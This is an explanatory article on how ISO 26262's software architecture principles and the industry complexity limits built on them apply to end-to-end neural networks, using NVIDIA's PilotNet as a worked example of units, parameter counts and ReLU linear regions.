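# Software modularity and complexity limits under ISO 26262 and monolithic neural networks

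## What does ISO 26262 ask of software architecture, and why?

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. It aims to prevent injuries caused by faults in the electrical and electronic systems, including software, of series-production cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011, adapting an older and more general industrial standard, IEC 61508, and the second edition in December 2018. Part 6 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers software development. ISO reviewed that part in 2024, kept it in force and marked it for revision. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, now covers artificial intelligence in vehicles.

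ISO 26262 addresses malfunctions. A lane-keeping system that works as its developers intended but can't detect a worn line in low sun has not malfunctioned in this sense. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, place such performance limits under a companion standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. They also point out that ISO did not design ISO 26262 with machine learning in mind. Its rules on structure assume that people specify what each piece of software must do, write it, and check it against that specification.

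### Risk levels and the V model

Under the standard, developers start by listing hazards, the dangerous events that a malfunction could cause. They rate each one by how badly it could hurt someone (severity), how often the driving situation occurs (exposure) and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm (controllability). The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Hazards below A get the label QM, for quality management, and need no special safety work. The level applies to a particular safety function rather than to the whole car. LDRA's *ISO 26262 a Pain in the ASIL?*, a briefing from a maker of software testing tools, gives automatic braking as an example of ASIL D and in-car entertainment as an example of ASIL A.

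Each hazard leads to a safety goal, which takes on the hazard's ASIL. Engineers refine the goal into requirements for the system and finally for the software, and the ASIL passes down at every step. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the standard rests on the idea that enough rigour in development brings the remaining risk down to an acceptable level, and the ASIL determines how much rigour is enough. It doesn't set a permitted failure rate for the software, so a developer can't satisfy Part 6 merely by measuring a low failure rate.

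The development steps form a V. Engineers work down the left side, where they write the software safety requirements, design the architecture, and then design and write the units. They then work up the right side, where they verify the units, integrate them and verify the result, and test the complete software on the target hardware or something close to it. Each step on the right checks the work of the step across from it.

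The architecture divides the software into a hierarchy of components and defines how they interact. Each component consists of one or more units, which are the smallest parts that developers can test separately. The 2018 edition requires developers to take the architectural design down to the level where they can identify the units. They must allocate the safety requirements to components and then to units, and build each component to the highest ASIL among the requirements allocated to it. If the embedded software contains components with different ASILs, developers must treat all of it as having the highest one, unless they can show that the components meet the standard's criteria for coexistence. This gives carmakers a financial reason to separate components, because a diagnostic logger that can't interfere with the brakes doesn't have to be developed to the brakes' ASIL.

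### The architectural principles

In the 2018 edition, Table 3 of Part 6 lists nine principles for architectural design, five of which concern how to divide up software. The recommendation levels below follow Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE*, a tool vendor's handbook that reproduces the standard's tables. Two plus signs mean "highly recommended" and one means "recommended".

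| Principle | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate hierarchical structure of components | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Restricted size and complexity of components | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Restricted size of interfaces | + | + | + | ++ |
| Strong cohesion within each component | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Loose coupling between components | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |

The remaining four cover scheduling, shared resources, interrupts and the spatial isolation of components. The first two are highly recommended at every level, and the last two are highly recommended at level D and recommended at lower levels.

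The 2011 edition differs mostly in phrasing, and its differences don't change the purpose of the five principles. It used "high" cohesion and "restricted" coupling where the current text uses "strong" and "loose", and its row on component size did not mention complexity. Its list was also shorter. Salay and Czarnecki, working from that edition, counted seven architectural design practices among 83 software methods in Part 6.

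According to the footnotes to ISO's table, "restricted" means that developers should minimise size and complexity in balance with other design considerations, so there is no fixed limit. For cohesion and coupling, ISO suggests separation of concerns, which means keeping the code that serves one purpose together and separate from all other code.

### How binding the tables are

The tables in ISO 26262 rate each method for a given ASIL. "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means that ISO takes no position for or against the method. Even a highly recommended method is partly optional, and the developer's obligations depend on how the table's rows are numbered. If the rows have plain numbers (1, 2, 3), the developer must apply all the recommended methods or explain in writing why a substitute meets the requirement. If the rows have letters (1a, 1b, 1c), the developer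 chooses an appropriate combination, which may include methods that aren't in the table. The developer should prefer methods with the higher mark and must write a rationale for the choice.

The architectural principles are labelled 1a to 1i, so the looser rule governs them. ISO (2011) required a rationale that the selected combination of methods complies with the requirement. The 2018 text loosened the rule further by also allowing a single selected method, if the developer can justify it.

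But for these principles, the rationale has to show compliance with clause 7.4.3, which is a requirement and not a recommendation. Under that clause, the architecture must be comprehensible, consistent, simple, verifiable, modular, encapsulated and maintainable, and the principles are the means of achieving this. A developer could in theory drop the table's cohesion row at ASIL D and argue that other measures make the design modular and comprehensible, but the design must still have both properties. The developer must also identify units and allocate requirements to them. This duty isn't in any table, so the freedom to choose other methods doesn't apply to it.

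A company may also depart from a requirement itself if it tailors its safety activities and shows that the requirement doesn't apply, or if it writes a rationale for why the non-compliance is acceptable and has that rationale evaluated under the standard's rules on safety management. This matters for a monolithic network, meaning a trained network with no internal parts that anyone specified, developed and tested separately. Part 6 doesn't ban such a network by name, but its developer will have trouble with the requirements that the table's methods are meant to satisfy, and choosing better methods may not be enough to meet them.

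### Cohesion, coupling and hidden decisions

Wayne Stevens, Glenford Myers and Larry Constantine set out this vocabulary in their 1974 paper *Structured Design*, long before the standard existed. The paper defines coupling as the strength of the association that a connection creates between one module and another. The more a programmer must know about module B to understand or change module A, the more tightly the two are coupled. They are loosely coupled if A only passes B a single number, and about as tightly coupled as possible if A can read or alter B's internal data.

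Cohesion is how strongly the contents of a module belong together. Stevens, Myers and Constantine ranked the kinds of cohesion. The lowest is coincidental cohesion, where pieces of code share a module for no real reason. A module whose parts merely run at the same time, such as a start-up routine that initialises ten unrelated things, ranks somewhat higher. The highest is functional cohesion, where everything in the module contributes to one task.

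People confuse cohesion with coupling. LDRA explains high cohesion as the result of "close linking between the modules" of a program, but this describes coupling, which developers should keep low according to the next row. The principles are hard to apply even when the definitions are clear. *Software Architecture in Practice* (2023) lists unclear boundaries between elements among the problems of decomposition, and gives the example of a component that serves both frequently and rarely changing requirements and becomes entangled with its neighbours as the system evolves.

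Two years before *Structured Design*, David Parnas's 1972 paper on the criteria for decomposing systems offered a way to find module boundaries. It compared two designs for a small program that builds an index. The first had a module for each processing step, and all the modules used the same data format. In the second, each module hid one design decision that might later change, such as how the program stores its lines of text. Both designs would work, but changing the storage format would require edits to every module in the first and only one in the second. Parnas called the second approach information hiding, and it is closely related to "encapsulation" in clause 7.4.3.

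### What the principles buy

An imaginary program that keeps a car in its lane could sensibly be divided into five components. The first reads the camera. A lane detector takes each image and returns a curve for each of the two painted lines, with a confidence value for each curve. A position estimator uses the curves to calculate the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. A controller converts those two numbers into a steering angle. A limiter caps the angle and its rate of change, and lets the driver override it by pulling on the wheel.

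Now suppose the team, in a hurry, writes one large component that finds the lines, adjusts the camera's exposure, picks the steering angle and updates the dashboard icon. The limiter still has its own file, but it reads the line-finding code's working memory, counts the bright edge pixels, and allows sharper steering when the count is high, because this felt better on the test track. A year later the supplier delivers a camera with a higher resolution. The pixel counts rise, so the limiter allows sharper steering and the car steers harder than anyone intended, even though nobody has edited the limiter.

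The hierarchy and cohesion of the better design make it easier to understand. An assessor who wants to know what stops a violent steering movement can read the limiter without first learning how the program finds lines. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, give easier comprehension by human assessors as one of two reasons why decomposition matters for safety. Inspection, in which people examine a design by a set procedure to find faults, depends heavily on this understanding.

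Small components and narrow interfaces make it practical to test each component separately. The controller takes two numbers, so a tester can cover its range of inputs fairly densely on a laptop with no camera attached. Each extra input multiplies the combinations to test. *Planning Software Architecture and Modeling Patterns for ISO 26262 Compliance*, a paper by Groß, Moore and Lee from the engineering software company MathWorks, advises developers to pass a unit only the signals it needs, since testers must otherwise do additional work to show that the unused ones have no effect. The paper also reports that many organisations find out late in development that they can't test their algorithms to the coverage ISO recommends, typically because nobody managed the size and complexity of the units earlier. For coverage at ASIL D, tests should show that each condition in a decision can change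 the outcome by itself.

Loose coupling mainly limits how much must be reworked and rechecked after a change. In the tidy design, a new camera requires new work on the camera component and perhaps the lane detector, then a check that the detector still delivers curves of the promised quality. The earlier evidence for the limiter remains valid. In the hurried design, every change puts all the earlier evidence in doubt. If a car's software changes several times a year, rechecking everything gets expensive or, worse, gets skipped.

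Salay and colleagues' other reason for decomposition is compositional analysis, which means proving things about a system from facts about its parts. Suppose engineers establish that, in certain conditions, the detector and estimator together estimate the car's position in the lane to within 10 centimetres. Suppose they prove separately that the controller and limiter keep the car within 30 centimetres of the centre whenever the estimate is that accurate. The two results combine into a claim about the whole chain, without anyone having to analyse images and steering dynamics together. The combination is valid only if the parts interact solely through the stated interface. A limiter that also reads edge pixels would invalidate it, because the second proof does not cover that input.

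All of these gains come from keeping complexity within what people and their tools can handle. In *Analysis and Improvement of Model Architectures for Safety Related Systems*, Doerr and Bachmann (2018) also interpret the architectural principles as aimed at reducing overall complexity. Salay and Czarnecki class such design practices as fault prevention, separate from the testing and verification that find faults afterwards. Measures such as error detection are added as a backup.

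### Numbers that companies use

ISO gives no figure for how large or complex a component may be, so industry has supplied its own. The most common measure is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. Draw a routine as a graph, with a node for each block of code and an edge for each possible jump between blocks. The complexity is then

M = E − N + 2,

where E is the number of edges and N the number of nodes. For ordinary structured code this equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. A steering limiter that checks for an angle too far left, an angle too far right and a hand on the wheel has three decisions and a complexity of 4. The figure is also the number of independent paths through the routine, which makes it a rough guide to how many tests it needs.

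A group of German carmakers (Audi, BMW, Daimler, Porsche and Volkswagen) agreed on limits for individual functions in 2008. The functional safety consultancy exida reproduces them: cyclomatic complexity from 1 to 10, at most 50 instructions, at most five parameters, no recursion, and at most 80 distinct paths, excluding loops. A function can meet the complexity limit and still exceed the path limit. For example, seven independent if-statements in a row give a complexity of 8 but 2⁷ = 128 paths.

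Groß and colleagues cite a cyclomatic complexity of 30 or lower and fewer than 500 model elements. These figures come from guidance that MathWorks wrote with Bosch, Delphi, PSA, Renault and Valeo for software that engineers build as graphical models and then convert to code automatically. The 30 is consistent with the 10, since a model of a whole unit usually holds more than one hand-written function would. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are often debated and that no single measure is enough. For example, one chart of states and transitions can be extremely complex and still count as a single block. They also warn that making units too small makes them burdensome to manage.

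These numbers are conventions, and a company could defend different ones. They are all based on the assumption that complexity lies in things a tool can count in the source: decisions, instructions, parameters and blocks.

### Neural networks and PilotNet

A neural network is a program of a different kind. Its basic element, the artificial neuron, takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with one more number called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. Very often that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero:

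output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

For any given input, each ReLU is therefore either on or off, and the activation pattern is the list of which are on. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input. In a convolutional layer, which suits images, a small grid of weights (a filter) slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position, so a few dozen weights can respond to an edge anywhere in the image.

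Programmers choose the layers, but training determines the weights. The weights start at random values. The network processes examples for which the right answer is known, and an algorithm works out for each weight whether a slight increase or decrease would have reduced the error. It adjusts each weight slightly in that direction, and the process repeats, typically many thousands of times. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters.

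PilotNet is a convenient example because its maker, the chip company NVIDIA, published the full design. Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues described it in 2016 in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, slightly before it was named PilotNet. The input is one frame from a forward-facing camera, reduced to 66 by 200 pixels in three colour planes, or 39,600 numbers. The output is a single number, the inverse of the turning radius the car should follow. Bojarski and colleagues used the inverse because the radius becomes infinite when a car drives straight, while its inverse goes to zero. The network has a normalisation step that training doesn't alter, followed by five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The parameter counts in this table are calculated from the layer sizes, with one bias for each filter or neuron.

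| Layer | Values it produces | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 66 × 200 × 3 | none trained |
| Convolution, 24 filters of 5 × 5 | 31 × 98 × 24 | 1,824 |
| Convolution, 36 filters of 5 × 5 | 14 × 47 × 36 | 21,636 |
| Convolution, 48 filters of 5 × 5 | 5 × 22 × 48 | 43,248 |
| Convolution, 64 filters of 3 × 3 | 3 × 20 × 64 | 27,712 |
| Convolution, 64 filters of 3 × 3 | 1 × 18 × 64 | 36,928 |
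| Fully connected | 100 | 115,300 |
| Fully connected | 50 | 5,050 |
| Fully connected | 10 | 510 |
| Steering output | 1 | 11 |

The total is 252,219 parameters, consistent with the roughly 250,000 that Bojarski and colleagues report. The network is very small by current standards.

The NVIDIA team recorded people driving and paired each camera frame with the driver's steering at that moment. The training algorithm adjusted the network's weights to bring its output closer to the driver's steering. The team also used frames from two more cameras, mounted to the left and right, to simulate a car that had drifted off course, and paired these frames with steering that would bring the car back.

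A network like this, which maps raw sensor data directly to a driving output, is called end-to-end. It does roughly the same job as all the parts of the imaginary lane-keeping program before the limiter. No engineer at NVIDIA wrote a lane detector, a position estimator or a controller, or assigned any of these functions to a layer. Salay and colleagues therefore cite PilotNet as a design that does without the usual architectural components, such as lane detection and path planning.

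## What is a software unit in a neural network, and how large is it?

Part 6 requires the software units to be identified. This is easy in the imaginary lane-keeping program, because a programmer wrote each unit as a separate piece. PilotNet consists of a short program, a file of weights, and the layers and neurons they form together. It isn't obvious which of these, if any, is a unit under ISO 26262.

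ISO defines a unit as the smallest part of the software that developers can test on its own. By that definition, a single neuron could be a unit, since anyone can feed it numbers and check the weighted sum, but a safety assessor would learn nothing from the result. A useful unit should therefore meet two more conditions. First, it needs a specification, so that a tester knows what result to expect. The 2011 edition, as Salay and Czarnecki reproduce it, calls for a unit specification that covers both what the unit does and its internal design, in enough detail for someone to implement it. Second, it should be possible to develop the unit separately from the rest of the software. ISO's definition doesn't mention separate development, but Salay and colleagues include it in their idea of a unit, and much of the disagreement is about whether it belongs there.

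| Candidate | Does it have its own specification? | Can developers test it alone? | Can they develop it separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Yes, for the arithmetic | Yes | Yes |
| Neuron | Only a formula | Only the arithmetic | No |
| Layer | Only a size and a formula | Only the arithmetic | Rarely |
| Function found after training | Only a description written afterwards | Often | No |
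| Whole trained network | In part | Yes | Yes |

### The inference code

The inference code is the ordinary program that reads the weights, does the multiplications and returns the steering value. It passes all three tests. Its specification could require it to match a reference calculation for given weights and a given image, within a stated rounding error and a stated time. A programmer can write the code before anyone has trained the network, and the same code could later run a network that reads handwriting.

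Aviation already separates this step from training. In a study with the company Daedalean, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2021) distinguished developing a model from deploying it on the aircraft's hardware. A fundamental requirement was that the performance guarantees from development must still hold after deployment. This requirement is sensible for inference code, but it concerns whether the deployed model faithfully reproduces the trained one. A team could verify PilotNet's inference code to ASIL D and still not know whether the network keeps the car in its lane.

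Groß and colleagues advise developers to put all algorithmic content inside units, because full test coverage is harder to achieve at the level where units are joined. If PilotNet's unit is the inference code, the entire steering algorithm is outside the unit, in a data file.

Engineers already calibrate data that changes how a car's software behaves, such as the gain of a controller or the entries in a lookup table. They can explain what a gain is for, what range is sensible and what the car will do if the value is too high. A developer might want to treat a neural network's weights in the same way, but PilotNet's 252,219 parameters come with no such explanation, and changing one of them may affect the steering in some images and not in others.

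### Neurons, layers and hierarchy

A neuron's formula describes it completely, but only as arithmetic. A test of the neuron against this formula can fail only if the inference code is faulty, so it is another test of that code. PilotNet has 396 filters and hidden neurons, counting each filter once. Specifying each one would produce 396 formulas, but engineers could not trace a requirement such as "do not steer out of the lane" to any of them.

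Layers look more promising, because people drew the boundaries between them. Bojarski and colleagues designed PilotNet's convolutional layers more or less as a lane detector and its fully connected layers as a controller. But they warned that, because they trained the whole network together, nobody can cleanly separate the part that extracts features from the part that controls the car. The PilotNet team repeated the warning a year later in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017). Training does not confine perception to the convolutional layers or control to the fully connected ones.

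The layers don't satisfy ISO's hierarchy principle either. In a software hierarchy, each level hides some detail of the level below, so an assessor can learn what a component does without examining its internals. PilotNet's nine layers form a single sequence, with no intermediate level of description between them and the whole network.

The layers form a different kind of hierarchy, in which later layers build on what earlier ones compute. Bojarski and colleagues showed the network a picture of an unpaved road and found that the outputs of the first two convolutional layers traced the road's outline, although nobody had labelled outlines in the training data. For a picture of a forest with no road, the outputs were mostly noise. This is evidence that training can produce useful intermediate features, but it comes from only two pictures, and a hierarchy of features doesn't show which layer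 is responsible for which safety requirement. The NVIDIA team chose the layout of the convolutional layers by trying different configurations, so the boundaries between layers reflect what worked well in experiments.

The interfaces between layers can also be very large. PilotNet's first convolutional layer passes 72,912 numbers to the second. The last hidden layer passes only ten numbers to the output, the sort of narrow interface that Part 6 recommends. But none of the ten has a stated meaning, so a tester would have no grounds for calling their values right or wrong.

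A layer is also hard to develop separately. Developers often reuse a network on a new task by freezing its early layers and training new later ones. The new layers depend on the exact outputs of the frozen layers. Replacing the frozen layers with ones of the same size from another training run would usually break the network, even if the networks from both runs had driven equally well.

### Functions found after training

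The filters that trace the road's outline are a better candidate for a software unit than a whole layer, because they appear to do something people can name. Developers could test them on labelled images, using the labels as the expected result, and measure how often they mark the road's edge correctly.

In the V model, the specification is written before the software, but here somebody looks at the finished software and writes down what it seems to do. A description made to fit the software is unlikely to reveal that the software does the wrong thing. It may also be incomplete. If the same filters respond to tree shadows, and a later layer uses this response to judge the direction of a bend, then "road outline detector" leaves out something that affects the steering. The filters also could not have been developed separately, because they got their weights in the same training run as the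 rest of the network.

### The argument that units disappear

Salay and colleagues made the best-known argument against looking for units in an end-to-end network. The standard expects a hierarchy of components, but in end-to-end learning, training produces the entire system, including whatever architecture it has. They conclude that the unit level no longer exists in the conventional sense, where a unit is a distinct component that a team can develop independently of the architecture.

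Salay and colleagues then consider two other places to look for units. The first is a deep network's architecture of layers and connections, which they call a generic execution layer because training implements the required function. The same nine layers with different weights could do a different job, much as one processor can run many programs. The second is the trained network, where someone might find parts with distinct functions. They accept that this may be possible, but object that such structure emerges during training and is unstable, so retraining on a slightly different training set can change it arbitrarily.

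They say the instability arises because training usually settles on one of many local optima, meaning sets of weights that no small change would improve. Two of these sets can differ greatly in structure even if the networks behave similarly. Developers may then be unable to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment, because the network components it described no longer exist.

Simple arithmetic supports a weak version of this claim. Swapping two neurons in a fully connected layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. PilotNet's layer of 50 neurons has 50!, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴, equivalent orderings, and there is no reason to expect retraining to reproduce the old one. The label "neuron 17" therefore doesn't identify the same neuron from one version to the next. But an analyst might be able to match the neurons up again, and reordering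 them doesn't really change the network's structure. The stronger claim is that the functions themselves appear and disappear between versions. Only experiments on retrained networks can settle that, and Salay and colleagues assert it without reporting any.

The rest of the argument doesn't depend on instability, because even a stable road-outline detector would lack a prior specification, and nobody would have developed it separately.

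Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end use of machine learning, because such use is incompatible with the standard's assumption of a stable hierarchy of components. In their summary, they go further and recommend that the standard allow machine learning only at the component level. They also object that end-to-end training sometimes needs exponentially more examples than a system with a programmed architecture, citing a result by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua. A year later, Salay and Czarnecki likewise left end-to-end systems out of scope when they proposed an adaptation of Part 6 for learned components inside a conventionally designed architecture.

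Bojarski and colleagues had defended the opposite choice. They argued that people pick intermediate steps such as lane detection because they are easy to interpret, which doesn't guarantee the best driving. They expected that optimising everything together would eventually give better performance and smaller systems. On a typical drive in New Jersey, their car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another, and it covered 10 miles of a divided highway without an intervention. These results were impressive for a network trained on less than a hundred hours of driving, but they don't address Salay and colleagues' objection, which is about what assessors can examine.

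### Treating the whole network as one unit

The best reply is to treat the whole trained network as the unit. ISO's definition arguably permits this, because developers can test the network on its own and no smaller part of it has a specified function. The camera driver, the steering limiter and the other software keep their normal architecture, and the network is one component among them that takes in an image and outputs a steering command. One team can train it while another writes the limiter.

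Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) started from this assumption in *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review that grew out of a project with Volvo and other Swedish companies. They accepted that some process requirements can't apply to a learned unit, and pointed out that the standard already excludes model-based development, in which engineers draw software as diagrams, from some of its requirements. It is reasonable to argue from this precedent that ISO could also adjust its rules for software that engineers train.

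The unit still needs a specification, but the specification can only be partial. According to Salay and Czarnecki, functions that rely on perception may be impossible to specify completely, because nobody can list the necessary and sufficient conditions for something to look like a pedestrian. The training set cannot serve as the specification either, because it is a finite list of examples and does not define the correct output for other inputs. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers write the strongest partial specification they can, along with requirements for the data. For a steering network, the specification might include a requirement that the command for a given stretch of road stay the same when only the lighting changes.

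The most basic problem with this reply is that it stretches the principle of restricted size. Salay and colleagues anticipated an architecture with a single component, and noted that the standard's rules on component size and cohesion exist to prevent it. If a developer may call any amount of software a unit because it has no separable parts, a programmer could put the entire lane-keeping program into one tangled file and claim the same treatment. Someone who defends the network has to explain why it deserves an exception that the file doesn't. The most plausible explanation is that no one knows how to write the perception part by hand, which justifies a learned lane detector more easily than it justifies learning the whole program.

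Many of the standard's unit-level methods also don't work for learned components. Salay and colleagues counted 34 such techniques in the 2011 edition and found that about 40% don't apply to these components. Borg and colleagues say inspection and code coverage would need special treatment. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the methods by how strongly ISO recommends them. By that weighting, 97% of the testing methods but only 26% of the verification methods remain usable for a component that has a specification but that people can't interpret. These figures assume a full specification, so they are optimistic for a steering network.

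The whole-network unit therefore relies mainly on testing. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a literature review, compared the available techniques with the activities in IEC 61508, the parent standard. It found that module testing is still a valid activity for neural networks, but that there are no comprehensive criteria for deciding when the testing is adequate. Developers use coverage for ordinary code, but coverage is almost uninformative for inference code. A single test image gives close to 100% coverage, because it makes the program execute nearly every line and almost certainly both outcomes of the ReLU check. Salay and Czarnecki mention substitutes such as neuron coverage, which is usually the share of neurons that at least one test switches on, but an assessor would still need a reason to believe that a high value indicates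 a safe network.

The ASIL rules make the problem worse if the network does more than one job. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of an object detector that draws a box around each object and names it. If only the boxes matter for safety, the naming function doesn't need the same rigour. But in a single network, both outputs may depend on the same weights, so the developer would find it hard to show that changes made to improve naming can't affect the boxes. The safe course is to develop the whole network to the ASIL required for drawing the boxes.

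Most of this analysis dates from 2017 to 2019, but Fraunhofer IKS (2025), a German research institute, still finds that ISO 26262 doesn't fully address properties specific to AI. It describes ISO/PAS 8800 as only beginning to fill that gap.

### PilotNet's code passes every limit

Once the developer has chosen the whole network as the unit, the next principle is to restrict its size and complexity. The carmakers' limits from the previous section are easy to apply, at least to the code.

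A programmer could write PilotNet's convolutional layers with two short routines. The first takes a filter and a position in the image and sums the products of weights and inputs, using three nested loops (over the input planes and the filter's rows and columns). Each loop is one decision, so the routine's cyclomatic complexity is 4. The second loops over the filters and the output's rows and columns, calls the first routine each time, and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). Its three loops and the ReLU check give it a complexity of 5. The fully connected layers need one more, simpler routine, and the main program calls the layers in order.

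These complexities are well under the carmakers' limit of 10, and the program would easily meet their other limits too. Each routine needs about a dozen instructions and four parameters (the input, the weights, the output or position, and a description of the layer). None has more than two paths when loops are excluded, and none calls itself. An inspector could read the whole program in an hour.

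The code would pass the same metrics with random weights, or with weights trained to steer towards trees, because the code itself would not change. The metrics measure the code that runs the network, but the behaviour that could hurt someone depends on the weights. They work for handwritten software because a complicated decision there normally requires complicated code. Training can make a network's decisions more complicated without changing its code, so a measure of the network's complexity has to take the weights into account.

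### Counting parameters

The simplest substitute is the number of parameters, which developers know before training starts. Bojarski and colleagues report that PilotNet has about 250,000 parameters and about 27 million connections. It has more connections than parameters because a convolutional layer reuses its weights across the image. Either number could reasonably measure the network's size, but they differ by a factor of more than 100.

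Networks with the same name can also have different parameter counts. *Learning Label Encodings for Deep Regression* (2023) lists a PilotNet with 1.8 million parameters, seven times the original figure. Changing the image size alone can multiply the count, because the first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every value it receives. A safety document that refers only to "PilotNet" would not specify the unit's size.

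The more serious weakness is that the count ignores the parameters' values. If every weight were set to zero, the network would still have 252,219 parameters, but it would give the same steering command for every image. The count therefore reflects the network's potential complexity much better than its actual complexity.

### Activation patterns and linear regions

ReLU networks allow a more informative count. An activation region is a set of inputs that switch on the same ReLUs. Within it, every step in the network is a weighted sum, so the output follows one linear formula, which usually changes at the border. A linear region is a set of neighbouring inputs that share one formula. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, point out that many authors confuse the two. One linear region can contain several activation regions, for example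 where an entire layer is off and switching earlier neurons doesn't affect the output. Otherwise the two counts are usually very similar.

In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each ReLU switches along the straight line where its weighted sum equals zero. It is on to one side of the line and off on the other. One line divides the plane into two regions, and two crossing lines divide it into four. A third line that crosses both at different points passes through three of the four regions and splits each in two, which makes seven. Three ReLUs have 2³ = 8 conceivable on/off patterns but only seven regions, so one pattern never occurs.

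With d inputs, the lines become flat surfaces of d − 1 dimensions, called hyperplanes. Write R(n, d) for the number of regions with n ReLUs. The newest hyperplane is itself cut into R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces by the earlier ones, and each piece splits one old region in two. Therefore

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1),

and, starting from a single region when there are no ReLUs, this gives

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

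where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. The formula is exact if the hyperplanes lie in general position, as they do for random weights, and it is an upper bound otherwise. If two hyperplanes are parallel, for instance, they never cross and there are fewer regions.

Take a small controller with five inputs, such as the car's speed and its position in the lane, and one hidden layer of 50 ReLUs. The sum is

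1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936.

| Measure of the same small network | Value |
|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity of code that uses loops | 4 |
| Cyclomatic complexity with every ReLU written out as an if-statement | 51 |
| Parameters, with a single output | 351 |
| Activation regions | 2,369,936 |
| Conceivable on/off patterns, 2⁵⁰ | 1,125,899,906,842,624 |

Under the threshold of 30 that Groß and colleagues cite, the version with loops would pass and the version with if-statements would fail, although both compute the same function. That threshold isn't quite comparable with the 2.4 million regions, because cyclomatic complexity counts only independent paths. The carmakers' limit of 80 paths is a closer comparison. Written as 50 consecutive if-statements, the network has 2⁵⁰ paths through the code, but only about one in 475 million of them can occur. Even if a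 developer applied the limit of 80 to regions instead, a network with five inputs could have at most six ReLUs.

By the same formula, doubling the ReLUs from 50 to 100 raises the count to about 79 million, or 33 times as many. Keeping 50 ReLUs and doubling the inputs from five to ten raises it to about 13 billion, more than 5,000 times as many. Part 6's advice to keep interfaces narrow evidently applies to learned components too. A network that receives 39,600 pixel values is very different from one that receives five numbers, even if they have the same number of neurons.

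People cannot review millions of regions, but a computer might be able to analyze them all in a network this small. How much more computation larger networks would need is a question for formal verification.

### Why real networks have far fewer regions

The simple formula does not hold for a network with several layers. The surfaces on which later ReLUs switch can bend where they meet those of earlier layers, so they can divide the input space into many more regions. The number of regions is at most 2 to the power of the number of neurons, and researchers have built deep networks whose region counts grow exponentially with depth. One construction by Matus Telgarsky produces a sawtooth curve with 2ⁿ teeth from 3n + 4 neurons. With n = 20, that is over a million teeth from 64 neurons.

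Such networks are extremely fragile. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added slight random noise to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, and most of the teeth disappeared. They also proved that in ordinary networks with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows in proportion to the number of neurons, regardless of how the neurons are arranged in layers.

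Along the line, a neuron adds a new border each time its weighted sum passes the value at which the ReLU switches. It can add many borders only if the sum crosses that value many times, which requires either very large slopes or slopes that are carefully coordinated with the bias. Random weights rarely produce this, so each neuron adds only a few borders, and a neuron in a late layer adds about as many as a neuron in an early one.

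Training could in principle create the necessary coordination, so Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, until the networks classified 95 to 98% of the test images correctly. They counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started at about one region per neuron, dropped slightly early in training, and then recovered, staying close to its starting value throughout.

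Their paper on activation patterns reports a harder test. They trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for 5,000 random points in a plane, a task that should reward having many regions. For two-dimensional inputs, they expected roughly half the square of the number of neurons, or 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The network had about that many before training, and training increased the number by only a small factor. The general bound for 96 neurons is 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

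This result suggests that deep networks don't use most of their theoretical complexity, but it is less helpful for PilotNet. The rule behind the figure of 4,608 is that a network with n neurons and d inputs has about nᵈ/d! regions, where d! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d. If all PilotNet's hidden neurons are ReLUs, it has 107,032 of them, counting every position in the image, and 39,600 inputs. The rule then gives a number with about 34,000 digits, while the general bound, 2¹⁰⁷⁰³², has about 32,000, so the rule doesn't improve on the general bound with this many inputs. Hanin and Rolnick also hadn't verified the details for convolutional networks, although they expected similar results.

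Counting regions along a line remains manageable at this scale. If the result carried over to PilotNet, a line through two of its camera frames would cross roughly 107,000 regions. Developers could, for example, count the regions between a sunny frame and a shaded frame of the same road and look for places where the steering changes sharply from one region to the next.

However, if the region count depends mainly on the number of neurons and hardly changes during training, as the same experiments suggest, then this measure of complexity can't distinguish a network that drives well from one with random weights. Limiting the number of regions would in practice mean limiting neurons and inputs, which a developer could do directly.

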